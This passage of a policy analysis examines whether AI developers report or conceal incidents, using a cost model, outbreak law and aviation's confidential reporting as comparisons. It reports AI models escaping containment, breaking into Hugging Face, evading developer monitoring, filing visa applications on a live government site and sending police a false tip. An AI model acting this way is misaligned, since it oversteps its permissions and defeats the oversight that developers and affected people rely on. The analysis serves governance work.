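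American criminal law adds less to *C* than one might expect. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intended to enter a computer without authorisation. When a model breaks in without instructions, it is hard to identify anyone who had that intent. Civil lawsuits and consumer-protection cases are a greater concern for developers.

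A state also has reason to stay silent because reporting that a secret military model had escaped would reveal that it had built one, and other governments could respond by tightening controls on the chips it needs. But a foreign government that traced the model's activity to that state without any warning might mistake an accident for an attack, so *P* could be enormous. A private warning to the affected government would reduce that danger without prompting bans from other countries. The new US–China channel is meant to carry such warnings.

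### A developer whose logs nobody else can see

Suppose a model gets around its developer's monitoring for several hours during a test but never reaches anyone else's computers. The only evidence is in the developer's logs. The amounts, which are invented and in millions of dollars, are *A* = 2, *G* = 3, *P* = 40 and *C* = 100. The chance of discovery, *q*, is 0.05.

If the developer reports the incident, it can expect to lose 98, which is the loss from the reaction minus the value of the help. If it conceals the incident, it loses 3 for certain and has a 5% chance of losing another 140, so its expected loss is 10. Concealment would have the lower expected loss until the chance of discovery reached about 68%.

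Fines for failing to report can hardly change this on their own. With *q* at 0.05, *P* would have to rise from $40 million to $1.8 billion. California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would reach $1.8 billion only for a company with a turnover of at least $60 billion.

A discount for developers that come forward works better. Let *K* be the cost that a developer faces if it reports voluntarily, while a developer that others catch still faces *C* + *P*. Reporting is then at least as good as concealment when

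K ≤ A + G + q(C + P)

| Chance of discovery (q) | Highest cost at which the developer still reports (K) | Discount needed on the usual cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 47 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 103 | None |

The law would have to remove nearly all of the penalty for reporting if the chance of discovery is 5%, but only a quarter of it if the chance is 50%. Immunity and better detection therefore each reduce how much of the other a government needs.

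Neither gives a developer much reason to search its own logs. If the law punishes only deliberate concealment, a developer that never looks can expect to lose 8 in this example (3 plus a 5% chance of losing 100), compared with 10 if it finds the incident and reports it at the 88% discount. A law could deal with this by requiring developers to keep detailed logs and search them.

Federal agencies took a step in this direction in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance that NIST, the federal standards agency, published with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The guidance is voluntary. It recommends logs that are hard to alter and an investigation into the root cause of each incident, and it also covers near misses.

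### Who can see an AI incident?

The outbreak argument best fits incidents like the one in the example. An Ebola epidemic eventually fills hospitals and infects travellers, whereas a model that deceives its monitors may leave no trace outside its developer's servers. Gomez and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a developer sees a model help someone with a weapon but cannot see what that person does next. Most current laws require a report only after serious harm, so the developer may lawfully stay silent, and people may never connect the harm to the model.

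Other incidents are easier for outsiders to detect. A break-in leaves evidence on the victim's computers, as it did at Hugging Face. Developers can't detect some incidents at all. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, mention state influence campaigns that produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services and journalists uncovered them. Penalties for disclosure make no difference in such cases, because the developer has nothing to disclose.

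Developers may also miss what their systems do, so a late report, as with outbreaks, may mean that nobody noticed the problem sooner. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Companies' delays in disclosing AI incidents in 2026 could have come from caution about the facts, reluctance to lose business or both. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had entered the Medicare statistics service, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. Google confirmed Gemini's intrusions only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

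Anthropic's conduct is evidence against a strong deterrent effect. In October, after months of criticism of the industry, it disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when a practice version failed to load. It also disclosed that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. The police criticised the delay. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing the same month, which may have given it another reason to be open, since investors can sue a company that hides serious risks from them.

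The European Commission's response to OpenAI is more discouraging for developers. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required it to. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Regulators need to be able to ask for more than a company volunteers, but a developer in the same legal position might conclude that a partial report attracts more scrutiny than none.

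### Where the comparison with outbreaks fails

A country usually has an outbreak through bad luck, whereas an AI developer builds the model, tests it and is supposed to contain it. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty testing environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If so, part of what this reference calls a penalty for disclosure is liability that the developer deserves.

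The contrast is not absolute, because states can also be at fault in an outbreak. A government may have neglected its hospitals for years, and the IHR also cover accidental releases from laboratories, for which a state may well be to blame. A laboratory leak is probably the closest match for an AI incident, because the body with the best information is also the one most at fault. Even then, other states promise only to avoid unnecessary travel and trade restrictions, not to forgive negligence.

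Restrictions on a model can also work much better than restrictions on travellers. An entry ban usually only delays a disease, because infected people find other routes. If a developer runs a model on its own servers and switches it off, nobody can use it any more. The restriction may be the right remedy as well as a severe penalty for the developer, and a rule that prevented it would be dangerous. A restriction helps much less if the developer has published the weights, because other people can keep running their copies. It also helps less if the fault lies in how the company ran a test, since suspending the public version of the model would not fix that.

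Restrictions on the country that reports an AI incident make even less sense. One model may run in dozens of countries, and the reporting country's only connection to the developer may be that a victim lives there. If Australia reported a fault in an American model and other governments banned Australian software, the ban wouldn't affect the model. A ban on all American models would cover it, but would also block many models without the fault and leave out any Chinese or French model that has it.

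Four AI developers had similar incidents within months of each other in 2026. A government that had banned only OpenAI's models in July would have left the other developers' models running, much as the United States banned travellers from southern Africa when Omicron was already in Europe. Restrictions on AI should apply to every model that shares the fault, whether or not its developer reported anything.

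### The case against protecting reporters

Some penalties for disclosure are useful. If developers expect to pay for the damage their models cause, they have a reason to test more carefully. Shielding developers that report incidents could weaken that reason and leave victims without compensation. If an AI agent exposes a small company's customer data, the developer's frankness does little to help the company. Publicity also lets voters and legislators respond. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) used OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures to argue for legislation. Developers may dislike such a law, but it would also bind those that kept quiet, and voters are entitled to the facts they need to judge it.

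The effect on deterrence depends on the chance of discovery. In the same example, suppose a precaution costs $5 million and lowers the probability of an incident from 20% to 10%. A developer that expects to lose $98 million from each incident saves $9.8 million on average, so it takes the precaution. If a discount for reporting reduces the expected loss to $10 million, the precaution saves only $1 million, so the developer doesn't take it, and the critics of immunity are right in this case.

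But if the chance of discovery was only 5%, the developer would have concealed the incident and expected to lose $10 million anyway. It already had little reason to take the precaution, so the discount does not weaken deterrence, and it produces a report that the developer would not otherwise have made. The same discount would be a serious mistake if the chance of discovery was 70%, because the developer would have reported without it, and the discount would cut its expected loss from $98 million to $10 million.

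Protection is therefore easiest to justify for incidents that outsiders were unlikely to find. Officials can't measure how likely discovery was, but they could reduce penalties only for developers that report an incident before a victim, employee or journalist reveals it. They could also limit the reduction to fines and other official sanctions, so that victims can still sue for their losses. A developer that has done great damage would then still have some reason to stay silent, but that seems acceptable.

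Liability can also suppress information within a company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how, after a cyberattack, companies and their insurers sometimes call lawyers before safety engineers and bury the technical findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Hoefer sees the same risk for AI, because the details that help others prevent an incident also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when.

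### Confidential reporting in American aviation

The United States has separated reporting from punishment in aviation for about fifty years. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning had not reached the pilots who crashed. Flying, an aviation magazine, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to a fatal accident that showed airlines were not sharing such warnings.

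The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up the programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would trust the system more if the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, received the reports. The rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Anyone may report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, and the process works as follows:

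1. The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for names and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA sends it to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
4. NASA removes anything else that could identify the people involved, then analyses the report and shares the safety findings.

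The FAA promises not to seek the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them in enforcement, except for information about crimes or accidents. But it can still act if it learns of the same violation from another source. In that case it may record the violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
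- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Air Facts Journal explains that the FAA never receives the report itself but usually has other information about the event. Pilots who were probably caught on radar therefore have a strong reason to file, because the report may save their licence. Those whom nobody saw gain little from the waiver, but they also risk little by reporting, since NASA will remove their names. In the model's terms, the programme removes almost all of the penalty for reporting instead of relying on a high chance of discovery.

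A second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, works through agreements between the FAA and more than 500 airlines and other organisations. Its protection is also conditional, because FAA rules remove the safeguard against public disclosure if a review committee later decides that a report should not have qualified.

#### How well it works

Boldmethod, a flight-training company, says the programme has received over 1.5 million reports since April 1976. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. This record shows that people trust the programme, but not how many of them would have reported without it. It also doesn't show how many accidents the programme has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

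*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. The estimate is better evidence for having many reporting channels than for immunity, because a pilot who hits a bird has done nothing wrong and has little reason to hide it. At least ten other systems added to the reports in the main one, and the FAA runs eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

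#### What would carry over to AI

A programme like aviation's would suit AI near misses better than incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. NASA's system excludes accidents, and an intrusion that harms another company looks more like an accident than a near miss. SB 53 and the AI Act largely leave out near misses, so a voluntary programme could cover them without giving anyone immunity for serious harm.

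Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI reports. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train the most capable models. Anyone in the industry might guess which developer had filed an anonymous report about an unreleased model. NASA's system also protects individuals, while the consequences of an AI report fall mostly on a company. An engineer who used a similar system would still have to fear an employer who recognised the incident.

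Who receives the reports also matters. NIST looks most like NASA, since it writes standards and does not prosecute anyone. But the October guidance also directs reports to an intelligence agency, and the White House has put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for developers to report to the government. Companies may worry that reports will lead to export controls, despite any assurances in the guidance.

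### Other ways to separate reporting from punishment

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. A voluntary system run by a regulator won't attract many reports if the reporters expect fines. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and punishment. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a similar argument by Chatzipanagiotis, that reporting under the AI Act would improve if it were separated from liability and independent investigators were created. In American aviation, the FAA makes the rules while another agency investigates accidents. *Beyond Training* warns that without such a separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

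A legal duty to report can coexist with leniency. The EU's aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove names from reports, and promote a "just culture", in which people are punished for gross negligence or deliberate violations but not for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests the same approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. India's guidelines also propose a national incident database to which companies could report without the threat of a penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

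Confidential reporting protects trade secrets and prevents embarrassment, so it lowers *C*. But Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had publicly admitted to an escape. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, Anthropic might not have looked. Whoever receives the reports would need to send out prompt warnings that describe the fault without naming the developer, even if the industry can guess the name.

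**Limited immunity.** According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), reporting works best for risks that everyone in an industry wants to reduce, or when combined with "safe harbors", which protect those who report from some legal consequences. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that less severe incidents may precede every serious one. This makes near misses a good place to start offering immunity. They have no victims who need compensation, so the main objection to immunity hardly applies to them.

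**Penalties could be heavier for hiding an incident than for the incident itself.** *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes combining safe harbours with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. An opinion article in Independent Australia also argues for treating responsible reporting differently from concealment. But as the example shows, heavier penalties for concealment have little effect when it is unlikely to be discovered.

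An outside evaluator who can read a developer's logs raises *q* directly. In the example, raising *q* from 5% to 50% would reduce the discount needed from 88% to 25%. OpenAI allowed the independent evaluator METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but only after the incident had become public. To deter concealment, an evaluator would need continuous access and the right to publish or inform a regulator without the developer's permission.

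Protecting whistleblowers can also make concealment riskier. Suppose 20 employees know about an incident and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, that figure rises to about 64%. Real chances are not independent, because colleagues influence one another, but the example shows that protecting a few employees can do more than a large fine. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Alabama's demand for the names of OpenAI staff who had raised concerns could undermine such protection.

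The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that overly broad reporting requirements could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings. Its members would benefit from narrower requirements, so the argument deserves some suspicion. But aviation requires reports of accidents while relying on voluntary reports for many smaller problems, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

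### What an Article 43 for AI would have to say

These protections deal with companies and their regulators. States that report AI incidents would need a promise of restraint from other states, as Article 43 tries to provide for outbreaks. Nobody appears to have drafted one for AI. By analogy with the IHR, it might contain the following rules:

- A government may restrict a model because of evidence about the fault in it, but not because of which country reported the incident.
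- The restriction must be no broader than reasonably available alternatives, such as disabling one capability or limiting access to vetted users.
- It must apply equally to other models with the same fault, including those whose developers reported nothing.
- The government must send its reasons to an international body within 48 hours.
- The restriction ends when independent evaluators confirm that the developer has fixed the fault, unless the government shows new evidence of danger.
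- Victims keep their right to compensation, and governments may still punish negligence.

An AI equivalent of Article 43 would probably not have covered the American order of June 2026, because the article restrains countries other than the one that reports, and this order was from a government to its own company. If another government had imposed the same measure, the rules would have required it to explain why it cut off every foreign user instead of keeping access open for vetted users. The US government's own decision two weeks later suggests that vetted access was possible. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for assessing the security risks of such models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. Agreed rules would be of limited use without them, because governments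 would have few lesser measures to choose from.

Governments could break this agreement in the same ways they have broken the IHR. The appropriate level of protection would be as hard to define for AI as it is for disease. A ban on a foreign model would also protect ministers from criticism at home, while most of the harm would fall on other countries.

Two other problems are worse for AI than for outbreaks. A ban on a foreign model can benefit domestic competitors, so a government may want one for commercial reasons regardless of the danger. Governments also treat advanced models as a matter of national security and would probably insist on a security exception, as they do in trade agreements. WHO at least publishes advice that others can compare with what governments do, but AI has no equivalent body.

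Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaties before an AI crisis so that governments can adopt them quickly when one comes. Preparation would help with the drafting, but the IHR were already in place when governments restricted travel over Ebola in 2026. Völkerrechtsblog's *Ebola and International Health Regulations* treats those restrictions as a sign that international consensus behind the rules is still fragile.

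An AI agreement might be somewhat more effective because the United States and China can each do serious damage to the other's technology companies, which gives both a reason for restraint. Uganda could not retaliate against the United States. A smaller country that hosts data centres or discovers an incident, but has no large developer of its own, would be in much the same position.
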